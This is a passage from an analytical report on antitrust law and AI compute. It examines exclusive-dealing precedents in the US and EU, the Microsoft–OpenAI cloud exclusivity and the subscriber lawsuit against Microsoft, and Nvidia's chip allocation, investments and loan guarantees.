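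*Tampa Electric* replaced this with a fuller inquiry. Just before the first delivery, the coal company refused to perform, arguing that its own contract violated the Clayton Act. The lower courts agreed, because the plant would use a very large part of the coal burned in Florida. The Supreme Court instead considered all the places the power company could buy coal. About 700 producers could have supplied it, and the contract took up less than 1% of their sales. The Court also thought a secure fuel supply for a power company was in the public interest. A judge must now define the product and the area in which sellers compete, then estimate how much of that market the contract closes to rivals, considering the parties' strength and the likely effects over time.

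How a court defines the market could decide a case about compute. If an exclusive contract had covered all of OpenAI's compute in December 2025, it would have covered about 11% of the AI compute operating worldwide, 28% of what the five largest labs used, and 59% of what OpenAI and Anthropic used, according to Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of those five labs without a parent company to supply their compute. Courts usually look for a share of roughly 40% or 50% before they find that an exclusive contract violates section 1. A cloud company defending the contract would therefore argue for the widest market, while a rival cloud company challenging it would argue for the narrowest.

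A monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate section 2 even if they close off a smaller share of the market than section 1 usually requires. In the *Microsoft* case, the trial judge rejected the section 1 claim because Netscape could still reach people by post or download. The appeals court nevertheless found that the contracts violated section 2. Internet access providers were one of the two cheapest ways to distribute a browser, and Microsoft closed enough of that channel to keep Netscape's use too low to threaten Windows. The court required only that the conduct could reasonably have contributed to keeping the monopoly, not proof that a young competitor would have succeeded. A chip start-up could rely on that standard, since nobody can show how well its chips would have sold.

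#### Duration, exit and partial exclusivity

Some courts have presumed that a contract is lawful if the customer can end it within a year. *Dentsply* shows the weakness of that rule. The dealers in that case bought artificial teeth order by order and could leave whenever they liked, but none did, because they would have lost the brand that most dental laboratories wanted. The trial judge thought their freedom to leave was decisive, but the appeals court looked at what they actually did and reversed the ruling.

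McWane's policy also had no fixed term. Its new rival, Star, still grew to about 10% of the market within a few years, but the court found harm because Star would probably have grown faster without the policy. DeGraba's model shows the same kind of harm.

*ZF Meritor* matters for contracts that are not fully exclusive. The truck makers that bought from Eaton could buy some transmissions elsewhere, and Eaton's prices were above cost. The court rejected Eaton's argument that above-cost discounts are lawful, because truck makers could not do without its transmissions and risked losing more than a discount if they missed their purchase targets. But those targets were percentages of each truck maker's needs. Unlike a lab that commits to a percentage, a lab that commits to a fixed amount of compute can buy any additional compute it later needs from another supplier.

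The result in *Qualcomm* depended mostly on timing. The appeals court accepted that the Apple agreements looked somewhat like exclusive contracts. But Intel was the only serious rival for Apple's business, and it did not become viable until 2014 or 2015. The agreements delayed Apple's switch to Intel by no more than a year. A one-year delay would do more damage in frontier AI because the supply of computing power is growing so fast.

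#### The justification

If the plaintiff shows harm to competition, the defendant can offer a business reason for the contract. The plaintiff may then rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs it. Microsoft's only explanation was that it wanted developers to keep writing software for its platform, which the court saw as another way of saying it wanted to keep its monopoly. A cloud company that had to finance a new data centre would have a much better reason, but it would still have to explain why a guaranteed payment was not enough.

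### When a contract denies a rival its inputs

In all seven cases, the injured company was a seller that could not reach customers. Fewer precedents cover a buyer that cannot get supplies, such as a lab that cannot get chips.

The oldest case concerns electricity, which aluminium smelters use a lot of. The Aluminum Company of America, now Alcoa, got several power companies to promise not to supply any other aluminium maker. The government sued, and in 1912 Alcoa accepted a consent decree that cancelled the promises. Krattenmaker and Salop later used the case as a leading example of raising rivals' costs. John Lopatka and Paul Godek disputed this in 1992, arguing that competitors' costs had probably not risen. The decree is also a weak precedent because Alcoa agreed to its terms, so no judge had to weigh the evidence.

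The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1998 case against Mylan, a maker of generic drugs, is a closer match to paying a chip supplier to turn a rival away. Mylan had obtained exclusive ten-year rights to the active ingredients of two anti-anxiety drugs and offered the supplier a share of its profits. It then raised the price of one drug from about $11 to $377 a bottle. The parties settled for $100 million in 2000, so this case also ended without a judgment on whether the contract was lawful.

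Courts treat such an arrangement more strictly when competing suppliers agree to it together. In *Klor's* (1959), a San Francisco shop accused a larger competitor of getting ten appliance makers to stop supplying the shop. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott would be illegal without any study of its effect on the market. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), it limited that rule to agreements among direct competitors. If one chip designer promises a lab not to supply a rival lab, the rival must show harm to competition as a whole, not only to itself. It may not have to show this if several designers make the promise together. Toys "R" Us lost a case involving several suppliers in 2000, after persuading leading toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, each on the understanding that the others would do the same.

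#### Buying more than one needs

A lab could also starve its competitors by outbidding them. In *Weyerhaeuser* (2007), a sawmill in the Pacific Northwest said that a larger one had driven it out of business by overpaying for alder logs. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65% of the region's supply. A jury awarded damages that came to about $79 million after the automatic tripling in US antitrust cases, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict. Higher bids are a normal part of competition, so a plaintiff must prove two things:

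1. The high bids pushed the buyer's costs above what it earned from the products it made with the input.
2. The buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering those losses later, by using its power as a buyer to push input prices down.

The test fits AI labs badly. A lab that spends more on research than it earns might seem to meet the first condition every year, even with no plan to exclude anyone. The second condition concerns profit from cheaper chips, but a lab that had driven out its competitors would expect to profit from charging more for its models. Under current law, a plaintiff would find it very hard to win a case about hoarding accelerators.

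#### Refusing to sell

Under American law, even a monopolist can generally choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to Highlands, even at the full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11%. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up profitable sales for no apparent reason except to hurt a smaller competitor.

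In *Trinko* (2004), the Court placed *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. Verizon, a local telephone company, had failed to give rivals the network access that a 1996 statute required. The Court refused to add an antitrust duty to the statutory one. Verizon had never sold this access voluntarily, so its refusal did not suggest that it was sacrificing profit, and regulators were already supervising it.

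In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Jing applies these cases to Nvidia, which owns stakes in some of the labs it supplies. Jing knows of no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured those labs. (The article places the refusal cases under the Clayton Act, but they belong under section 2 of the Sherman Act.) Nvidia already sells to many labs, so if it cut one off, the case would look more like *Aspen* than *Trinko*. But the law is weakest in a shortage, when a refusal hurts a lab most, because *Aspen* requires a sacrifice of profit and a supplier then gives up almost none by refusing.

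The lab would have a better case if the refusal enforced a condition or carried out an agreement with another company. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), an Ohio newspaper that reached nearly every local family turned away advertisers who also used a new radio station, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. A dominant chip supplier would face the same objection if it moved customers down its queue because they bought from a competitor. And if a supplier refuses a lab because another lab paid it to, the contract between the supplier and the paying lab can violate section 1, which does not require proof that the supplier sacrificed profit.

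### The European presumption of harm

Article 102 of the EU treaty bars dominant companies from abusing their position. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the Court of Justice considered a vitamin maker that gave large customers rebates for buying all or most of their vitamins from it. The Court held that a dominant company abuses its position when it binds customers in this way, even if the customers ask for the arrangement. The Court did not require the kind of market study that American courts had adopted in *Tampa Electric*.

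The litigation over Intel's rebates weakened that rule. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, partly for giving loyalty rebates to computer makers such as Dell, HP and Lenovo. Such rebates raise concern because a rival can compete for only part of each customer's order. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 processors at €100 each and has to buy 70 of them from the dominant supplier. If it buys all 100 there, it gets 10% off and pays €9,000. If it buys only the 70, it pays the full €7,000. A rival can therefore charge no more than €2,000 for the remaining 30, or about €67 each. An equally efficient rival with costs of €70 per processor cannot win the order without losing money, even though the dominant supplier makes a profit charging €90.

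The General Court upheld the fine in 2014. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017 because the lower court had not examined Intel's evidence that an equally efficient rival could have matched the rebates. In 2022 the General Court found errors in the Commission's calculations and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice rejected the Commission's last appeal in October 2024.

Intel's win was only partial, because the courts left in place the finding that it had also paid computer makers to delay or cancel products that used AMD's chips. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for those payments in 2023, and the General Court reduced it to about €237 million in December 2025.

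On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on the ways dominant companies can unlawfully exclude competitors, and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). In *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the law firm White & Case considers them milder than the 2024 draft but still a departure from the older, more economic approach. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the case law and do not bind the courts.

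Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), exclusive dealing by a dominant company is presumed harmful, but the company can try to rebut the presumption. The presumption covers both exclusive purchasing and exclusive supply. For exclusive supply, the dominant company must be the buyer, so the presumption would apply to a lab that obtained a supplier's promise not to serve its rivals only if the lab were dominant. Dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% market share, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). A chip designer with two-thirds of the market could easily meet that test. None of the five large labs had a comparable share of compute, although a court would also look at the market for their models.

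A company can rebut the presumption by showing that the contract is short and covers little of the market. It can also show that the customer would have bought from it anyway, because no competitor could have supplied any part of the order. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on Qualcomm largely because Apple had no technical alternative for most of the chips concerned. But if competitors can supply only part of what a customer needs, the European Commission treats the rest as captive to the dominant supplier, which makes exclusivity more harmful.

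Contract terms based on a percentage of the customer's purchases count as more dangerous than fixed volumes, for the same reason Eaton's targets were a problem. A minimum volume can still amount to exclusivity if it covers most of the customer's needs and there is evidence that the supplier intended this. On duration, the Commission cites its 2019 decision on Broadcom, another chip company, in which it considered a term of one to three years to be long for the industry.

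European law also gives a lab more protection against a refusal to sell. A strict test, similar in spirit to *Trinko*, applies when a company developed an input only for its own use. The lab must show that the input is indispensable and that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the lab. But the input does not have to be indispensable if the company developed it for others to use, or if the company cuts off an existing customer that competes with it and has placed ordinary orders. Nvidia makes its accelerators for sale, so the easier test would probably apply to them. Google could have invoked the strict test for its early TPUs but would find that harder now that it offers TPUs to outside customers.

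Nobody has yet tested these rules on a large compute deal. The OECD found several investigations of AI chip designers but no completed enforcement action in the AI infrastructure supply chain.

### The Google search remedy

In the most important recent American judgment on exclusive contracts, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly by paying Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make Google the default search engine. The contracts covered about half of all US search queries.

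The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta entered on 5 December, restricts future contracts in three main ways. Google may not pay phone makers or carriers on condition that they exclude a competing search engine, browser or generative AI product. It may not make payment for placing one of its products conditional on placing another. Distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Google's AI products may last no more than a year. The restrictions last six years, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

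Google can still pay to be the default. Mehta refused to ban the payments because he expected a ban to harm the companies that receive them. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome, but he ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their qualification.

The court's order against Google covers generative AI, although that was not one of the markets in which Google had broken the law. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that chatbots had become a threat to search engines, and Google could have used its power in search to dominate them too. The government wanted the order to cover any product that uses generative AI. Judge Mehta limited it to products whose main function is answering questions on a wide range of topics, because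 the broader wording would have covered products like Gmail and Google Photos.

The restrictions cover how Google distributes finished products, not its chips or cloud services, so Google can still sign a ten-year TPU contract with a lab. But Mehta was willing to protect a new market from a monopolist in an older one, and another judge might do the same in a case about compute. The one-year limit would be harder to apply there, because a data-centre owner needs years of guaranteed revenue to repay its lenders, while a phone maker can change its default search engine without building anything.

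Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won its position fairly and that Apple was always free to promote other search engines (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). It also wants to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from the data sharing. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Google, objects that the order extends to AI markets that were never part of the trial (*United States v. Google LLC*, 2026). The government and the states want the appeals court to go further and ban payments for default placement (Economic Liberties, *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*).

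The appeals court had not ruled by early December 2026. The two sides had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

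## Microsoft's exclusive cloud contract with OpenAI, 2019–2026

In 2019, OpenAI agreed to get its computing capacity only from Microsoft, a commitment that lasted until January 2025. Microsoft also gained special rights to sell OpenAI's models, and some of those rights lasted until April 2026. The exclusive purchasing commitment limited OpenAI and took a customer away from rival clouds. The sales rights stopped those clouds from offering OpenAI's models to their own customers. Nothing in the published terms stopped Microsoft from renting chips to other labs.

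### How the agreement changed

OpenAI was one of Google's largest cloud customers, paying it more than $120 million over 2019 and 2020. On 22 July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its "exclusive cloud provider". *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed by the law firm Bathaee Dunne for a group of ChatGPT subscribers, quotes press reports that much of the money came as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In its press release, Microsoft described its sales role more loosely, as OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new technology.

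In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services, and each company could sell the resulting technology independently. OpenAI's announcement shows that the cloud exclusivity began in 2019, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates it from the 2023 agreement.

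| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where customers could get its models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | OpenAI, with Microsoft as preferred commercial partner |
| January 2023 | Azure only | OpenAI or Microsoft, but no other cloud |
| January 2025 | Other clouds for new capacity, if Microsoft declined the business | No change: Azure was the only cloud with the API |
| October 2025 | Any cloud, but with a promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services | API still only on Azure; other products on any cloud |
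| April 2026 | Any cloud, with Azure as the main one | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |

The January 2025 change gave Microsoft a right of first refusal over new capacity. This can discourage competing suppliers, who might spend months preparing an offer only for Microsoft to take the business. The right matters less when chips are scarce, because Microsoft can only take business it has the chips to serve.

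Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation. It kept its exclusive rights to the API, so a company that wanted to build OpenAI's models into its software through a major cloud still had to use Azure. The deal also removed OpenAI's planned consumer hardware from the technology Microsoft had rights to.

Microsoft's last exclusive rights ended on 27 April 2026. The amendment announced by OpenAI (2026) allows OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Amazon's chief executive said the same day that OpenAI's models would be available on Amazon's cloud within weeks.

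Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as what Microsoft got in return for ending the exclusivity. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, but with a cap on the total.

Those payments also no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. The 2023 agreement was to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, which the companies defined as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI did not expect any profit until 2029, so the original end date was far away and hard to predict.

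### What each company gained, and what strained the deal

OpenAI gained computing power that it could not have paid for from sales. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and the two companies had built supercomputers together. Microsoft gained a large cloud customer and could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including Bing and its Copilot assistants. It also took 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

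In June 2024, OpenAI was earning about $3.2 billion a year from chatbot subscriptions and API fees. If the 20% share applied to all of it, Microsoft was receiving about $640 million a year. Microsoft was also earning roughly $1 billion a year by selling OpenAI's models through Azure, and passing about $200 million of that to OpenAI. OpenAI was also paying Microsoft for Azure compute, and it lost perhaps $5 billion in 2024.

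The number of paying ChatGPT subscribers rose from 5.8 million to 15.5 million during 2024, and OpenAI ran short of chips. In October Sam Altman, its chief executive, blamed limited compute for delays to products, including a feature to let ChatGPT's voice mode respond to images from a phone's camera. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month because it did not have enough GPUs for everyone else. A month later it limited how many images users could generate.

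OpenAI had already begun to use other suppliers. In June 2024, while Microsoft's exclusivity was still in force, Oracle announced that it would provide extra capacity for OpenAI as an extension of Azure, with Microsoft's agreement. In March 2025, CoreWeave announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. Google followed in May.

OpenAI's relations with Microsoft got worse while it was finding these suppliers. OpenAI wanted to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up, for $3 billion, but did not want Microsoft to get rights to Windsurf's technology. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking regulators to review the contract. OpenAI never did so, and the two companies settled their differences in the October agreement.

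In that 2025 agreement, Microsoft accepted a $250 billion purchase commitment from OpenAI in place of exclusivity. In 2019 OpenAI had too little revenue to make a credible promise to spend billions, but it could offer exclusivity. The original clause is therefore easier to justify than its survival through 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's sales were growing quickly and it could have guaranteed much larger payments.

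### The subscribers' lawsuit

Eleven ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, but not OpenAI, in a California federal court on 13 October 2025, in *Bryant v. Microsoft*. They wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had bought a subscription since ChatGPT's launch, and they asked for triple damages and an injunction. Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025) reports that they asked the court to separate Microsoft's generative AI business from the rest of the company.

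Every chatbot answer uses compute, and Microsoft controlled OpenAI's supply while selling a rival chatbot, Copilot. Bathaee Dunne argue that Microsoft refused to expand that supply, which limited how much OpenAI could offer and forced it to charge more or provide a worse service. Microsoft allegedly profited from its share of OpenAI's inflated revenue and from higher Copilot prices, and gained time to improve its own products.

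The case is unusual for one about exclusive purchasing because the alleged victim is OpenAI, the buyer that signed the contract, and the plaintiffs are OpenAI's customers. The theory is closer to input foreclosure. OpenAI had promised not to use other cloud providers, so Microsoft did not need to persuade them to refuse OpenAI.

The subscribers paid about $20 a month both before and after the compute contract loosened, so they could not cite a drop in the subscription price and relied on API prices instead. Developers who use the API pay for each token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes, while subscribers pay a flat fee for a service with usage limits. When compute is scarce, a company can raise the price per token or give subscribers less for the same fee. The subscribers therefore treated API prices as a measure of what they said they were losing through slower answers,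 tighter limits and weaker models.

That reasoning is sound in that a flat price can hide a decline in quality. But calculating damages requires estimating what subscribers would have received under a different contract, and a change in one model's API price is a poor measure of that.

### The June 2025 price cut

On 10 June 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI would rent computing capacity from Google. The same day, Altman announced an 80% price cut for o3, OpenAI's most powerful reasoning model. The price per million tokens fell from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output. Bathaee Dunne call this a natural experiment. They argue that Microsoft's restriction must have kept prices high because prices fell as soon as Microsoft relaxed it.

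But the contract had changed in January, not on 10 June, when Reuters reported a deal that one of its sources said the companies had finalised in May. Since January, OpenAI had been able to seek new capacity elsewhere, although Microsoft still had some control through its right of first refusal. By June, OpenAI was already using Oracle and had signed with CoreWeave.

January 2025 would be a better date for the experiment, except that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January, one day before Microsoft announced the right of first refusal. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, far below OpenAI's prices for its larger reasoning models. OpenAI cut some prices in February and introduced o3-mini, a cheaper model. The timing is equally consistent with the plaintiffs' theory and with competition from DeepSeek.

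OpenAI gave developers another explanation for the June cut, saying it had made the software that runs o3 more efficient without changing the model. A company in a dispute with its main supplier might have reasons to keep quiet about that supplier's role, but the explanation is plausible. Better software lets the same chips produce more tokens, and OpenAI can introduce it for all customers at once.

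New chips would have had to arrive very quickly to produce the same effect. Suppose OpenAI had set o3's price high to ration scarce capacity, and customers would spend the same total on o3 at any price. At one-fifth of the old price, they would use five times as many tokens. If demand were half as sensitive to price, they would use about 2.2 times as many. OpenAI would need to increase its capacity for o3 by the same factor, through additional chips, chips taken from other models, or better software. A contract finalised in May could have made OpenAI more willing to cut its price, but it is unlikely to have supplied all that capacity by 10 June.

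Renting cheaper chips could not explain the cut either. Even if OpenAI had moved all of o3 to Google and compute were its only cost, Google would have had to charge one-fifth of Microsoft's price to account for the cut.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's prices were 136 times those of its competitors. The number comes from a YouTube video in which Theo Browne, a software developer, divided the $150 that OpenAI charged per million input tokens for o1 Pro by the $1.10 it charged for o3-mini. Both are OpenAI models, and the same compute contract applied to both, so the contract cannot explain the difference in price.

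| Model | Developer | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 Pro | OpenAI | $150 | $600 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | $1.10 | $4.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | $3 | $15 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | $0.10 | $0.40 |

The table shows prices from March 2025, when OpenAI charged less for o3-mini than Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the contract did not impose a high minimum price on everything OpenAI sold. o1 Pro cost 50 times as much as Claude for input text, but OpenAI's 80% price cut in June applied to o3, which had cost about three times as much as Claude.

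Some of the alleged improvements in quality have similar problems. The complaint credits the Google deal with new image generation features, but its account of the shortages puts the image generator's release in March, before the deal. The complaint also mentions GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Google's chips may have helped serve that model, but OpenAI had probably done most of the work on it before the deal.

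The exclusive contract may still have caused harm. OpenAI was short of compute in 2024, and a customer with one permitted supplier has less bargaining power than a customer with several. But the price cut does not measure the contract's effect. Internal records would be much better evidence, particularly if they showed that Microsoft had turned down requests it could have met while another cloud had chips available. Those records would need to cover the years before the price cut, because the damages period runs from 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2025.

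### Would Microsoft have gained by starving OpenAI?

Microsoft had a reason to limit OpenAI, which was a rival, but it also had reasons to help it grow. As a rough example, suppose a compute limit costs OpenAI $100 in subscription revenue, so Microsoft loses $20 from its 20% share. Suppose also that chips are scarce enough for Microsoft to rent the unused capacity to someone else at the same price. Limiting OpenAI then pays only if it raises Microsoft's profit from Copilot by more than $20.

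How much Copilot gains depends on where customers go when they leave ChatGPT. Bathaee Dunne gives two estimates of chatbot market shares in mid-2025. One puts ChatGPT at 82.65% and Copilot at 4.59%, and the other puts them at 60.4% and 14.1%. If departing customers switched to other chatbots in proportion to those shares, Copilot would get 26% of them on the first estimate and 36% on the second. At equal prices, Microsoft would break even if Copilot kept as profit about 76 cents of each additional dollar of revenue on the first estimate, or 56 cents on the second.

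Chatbots are expensive to run, so margins that high seem doubtful. Microsoft would also lose some of the value of its investment in OpenAI. But the calculation leaves out any price increase for Copilot's existing customers, and the market shares it uses are uncertain. It suggests that Microsoft could have deliberately starved OpenAI of compute, but not that doing so would clearly have been profitable. A simpler explanation is that Microsoft was short of chips itself, or did not want to risk building enough data centres to meet OpenAI's forecasts.

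The complaint cites Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as evidence against Microsoft, on the grounds that a company entitled to part of OpenAI's sales would have supplied as much compute as possible unless it wanted to weaken a competitor. But 20% of the extra revenue may not justify the cost of building another data centre.

### Microsoft's defence and the ruling

In December 2025, Microsoft filed one motion to dismiss the case and another to send the subscribers to private arbitration. It called the claims devoid of fact and economic sense (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). The subscribers opposed both motions in January 2026, according to Law360's case summary, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*.

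At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Microsoft argued that the alleged injury was, in Miller's words, "indirect and speculative" (*Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, 2026). The subscribers had bought from OpenAI, which alone set their prices. To connect the contract to their bills, they had to show that Microsoft withheld compute, that OpenAI could have found more elsewhere, and that it would have passed the benefit on to them. OpenAI might instead have used the extra chips for research or to reduce its losses.

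Microsoft also argued that the subscribers were complaining about the wrong market, since the contract concerned cloud services and they claimed harm in consumer AI, according to TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'*. This argument is weaker as economics, because input foreclosure causes harm in the market for the finished product. But antitrust law limits who can sue over such harm, and OpenAI, which rented the compute, had a more direct claim than its customers.

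The parties disagreed most sharply about whether the contract was horizontal, meaning between competitors. If two competitors agree to limit what one of them sells, a court can condemn the agreement without a detailed study of the market. The subscribers said this rule applied because ChatGPT competes with Copilot. Microsoft replied that it had acted as a supplier. Microsoft's position seems stronger, because OpenAI's promise to buy compute only from Microsoft would reduce ChatGPT's output only if Microsoft then supplied too little. The subscribers argued in the alternative that the contract was unlawful under a detailed study of its effects on the market.

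Microsoft's arbitration argument was less persuasive. ChatGPT users agree to an arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms, and Microsoft said users could not avoid that clause by suing a different company over the same service. Judge P. Casey Pitts questioned at the hearing why an agreement with OpenAI should govern claims against Microsoft.

In September 2026 Pitts refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The complaint had also included a claim under California's unfair competition law. Pitts did not decide why o3's price fell or whether Microsoft had withheld chips, because a motion to dismiss tests only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. The dismissal is still a setback for other customers who might want to sue over a lab's compute contract.

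### OpenAI stayed at the frontier

OpenAI was able to train frontier models while Azure was its exclusive cloud. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and both were among the most capable models in the world. By December 2025, after it had added other suppliers, OpenAI probably used more compute than any other lab.

The known shortages mostly affected products. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.5 when it ran out of chips to serve the model widely. A lab short of chips can protect its research by limiting what users get, and final training runs take only a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute. A supplier would therefore have to cut a lab's compute severely, or for a long time, to stop it from training a leading model. Smaller shortages can still reduce the revenue that pays for later models.

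It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have advanced faster with more suppliers. From 2023 it might have attracted offers from several cloud providers. In 2019 its alternatives were much worse, and Microsoft's money and supercomputers probably helped OpenAI reach the frontier more than the exclusivity clause slowed it down.

Microsoft also needed OpenAI to succeed. It had built Copilot on OpenAI's models and had little to replace them with, so stopping OpenAI from building frontier models would have damaged Microsoft's own products. That dependence was weakening by April 2026, when Microsoft released several models of its own, but by then OpenAI could rent compute from other companies.

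## Nvidia as supplier, investor and lender

Microsoft had power over OpenAI because OpenAI had promised to use no other cloud. No frontier lab has publicly promised to buy only Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia can still affect how much compute each lab gets. It chooses which orders to fill first. It also owns shares in labs and clouds, guarantees some of their leases, and has reportedly told some clouds which customers they may serve.

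Nvidia's profits pay for this. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres, more than twice as much as a year earlier, at a gross margin of about 75%. At that margin, it makes about $4.5 billion on $6 billion of chips, before research and overheads. Nvidia can therefore afford to support borrowers that a bank, which earns only a fee for guaranteeing a cloud company's debt, would turn away.

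### Who gets chips first

When buyers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver, their place in the queue can matter as much as the price. Quarterly sales of computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, so if a cloud provider waits six months for an order, those sales will have grown by about 58% and its chips will be a much smaller share of the total. A lab that rents from that provider also has to wait, even if it has no contract with Nvidia.

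Nvidia does not publish its order book or the rules it uses to rank customers, so outsiders cannot check its statements about how it treats them. On an earnings call in February 2024, Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company tries to allocate chips fairly and avoids sending them to data centres that are not ready. In September 2025, after Nvidia announced a plan to invest in OpenAI, a spokesperson told Reuters that every customer would remain a priority, with or without an equity stake.

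Sending chips to customers that are ready for them is sensible because it keeps accelerators from sitting unused. But the rule favours companies that already have buildings and electricity, and Nvidia now helps some customers get both. Nvidia could therefore follow the rule strictly and still have a large say in who gets chips first.

### From a letter of intent to a campus in Ohio

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, about five times the power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year. Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The agreement was only a letter of intent, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) explains, though many news reports treated it as a finished deal. Nvidia soon warned in a securities filing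 that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements". In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that there was still no definitive agreement and said that Nvidia had left the plan out of its $500 billion forecast for data-centre bookings. Nvidia had nevertheless listed the partnership among the highlights of its November results.

The original plan would have worked somewhat like a loyalty rebate, tying Nvidia's money to OpenAI's use of Nvidia's systems. If OpenAI had filled its next data centre with another designer's chips, it would have waited longer for the next instalment.

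The companies dropped that link in February 2026, when Nvidia committed $30 billion to buy OpenAI shares without any deployment milestones. OpenAI also committed to using dedicated capacity on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. Tech Times describes this commitment as binding. Huang said in March that the $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

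Nvidia then took on a different kind of risk by agreeing to support the construction of a campus in Pike County, Ohio, a plan it announced on 17 August 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return for Nvidia's support, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the campus, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

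Nvidia's guarantee protects SB Energy and its lenders if OpenAI cannot pay. Nvidia would then support certain lease and power payments and guarantee the value of parts of the completed infrastructure (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). Its total payments are capped at $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts, according to Nvidia's filing (quoted in Universal Asset Owners, 2026). Nvidia may extend its support to the rest of the 8-gigawatt campus but is not obliged to.

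| Date | What the companies announced | What was binding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Up to $100 billion from Nvidia as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of its systems | No definitive agreement to invest |
| February 2026 | $30 billion from Nvidia for OpenAI shares | Nvidia's investment, and reportedly OpenAI's commitment to use Vera Rubin capacity |
| August 2026 | An 8-gigawatt campus that OpenAI will lease and Nvidia will equip | Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts, under certain conditions |

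Nvidia first explained those conditions publicly in November, when Kress said that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If the project stalls before that, Nvidia owes nothing, so the guarantee was less certain in August than the $105 billion headline figure made it seem. Even a conditional guarantee can help SB Energy raise money, because lenders can attach the same conditions to their loans.

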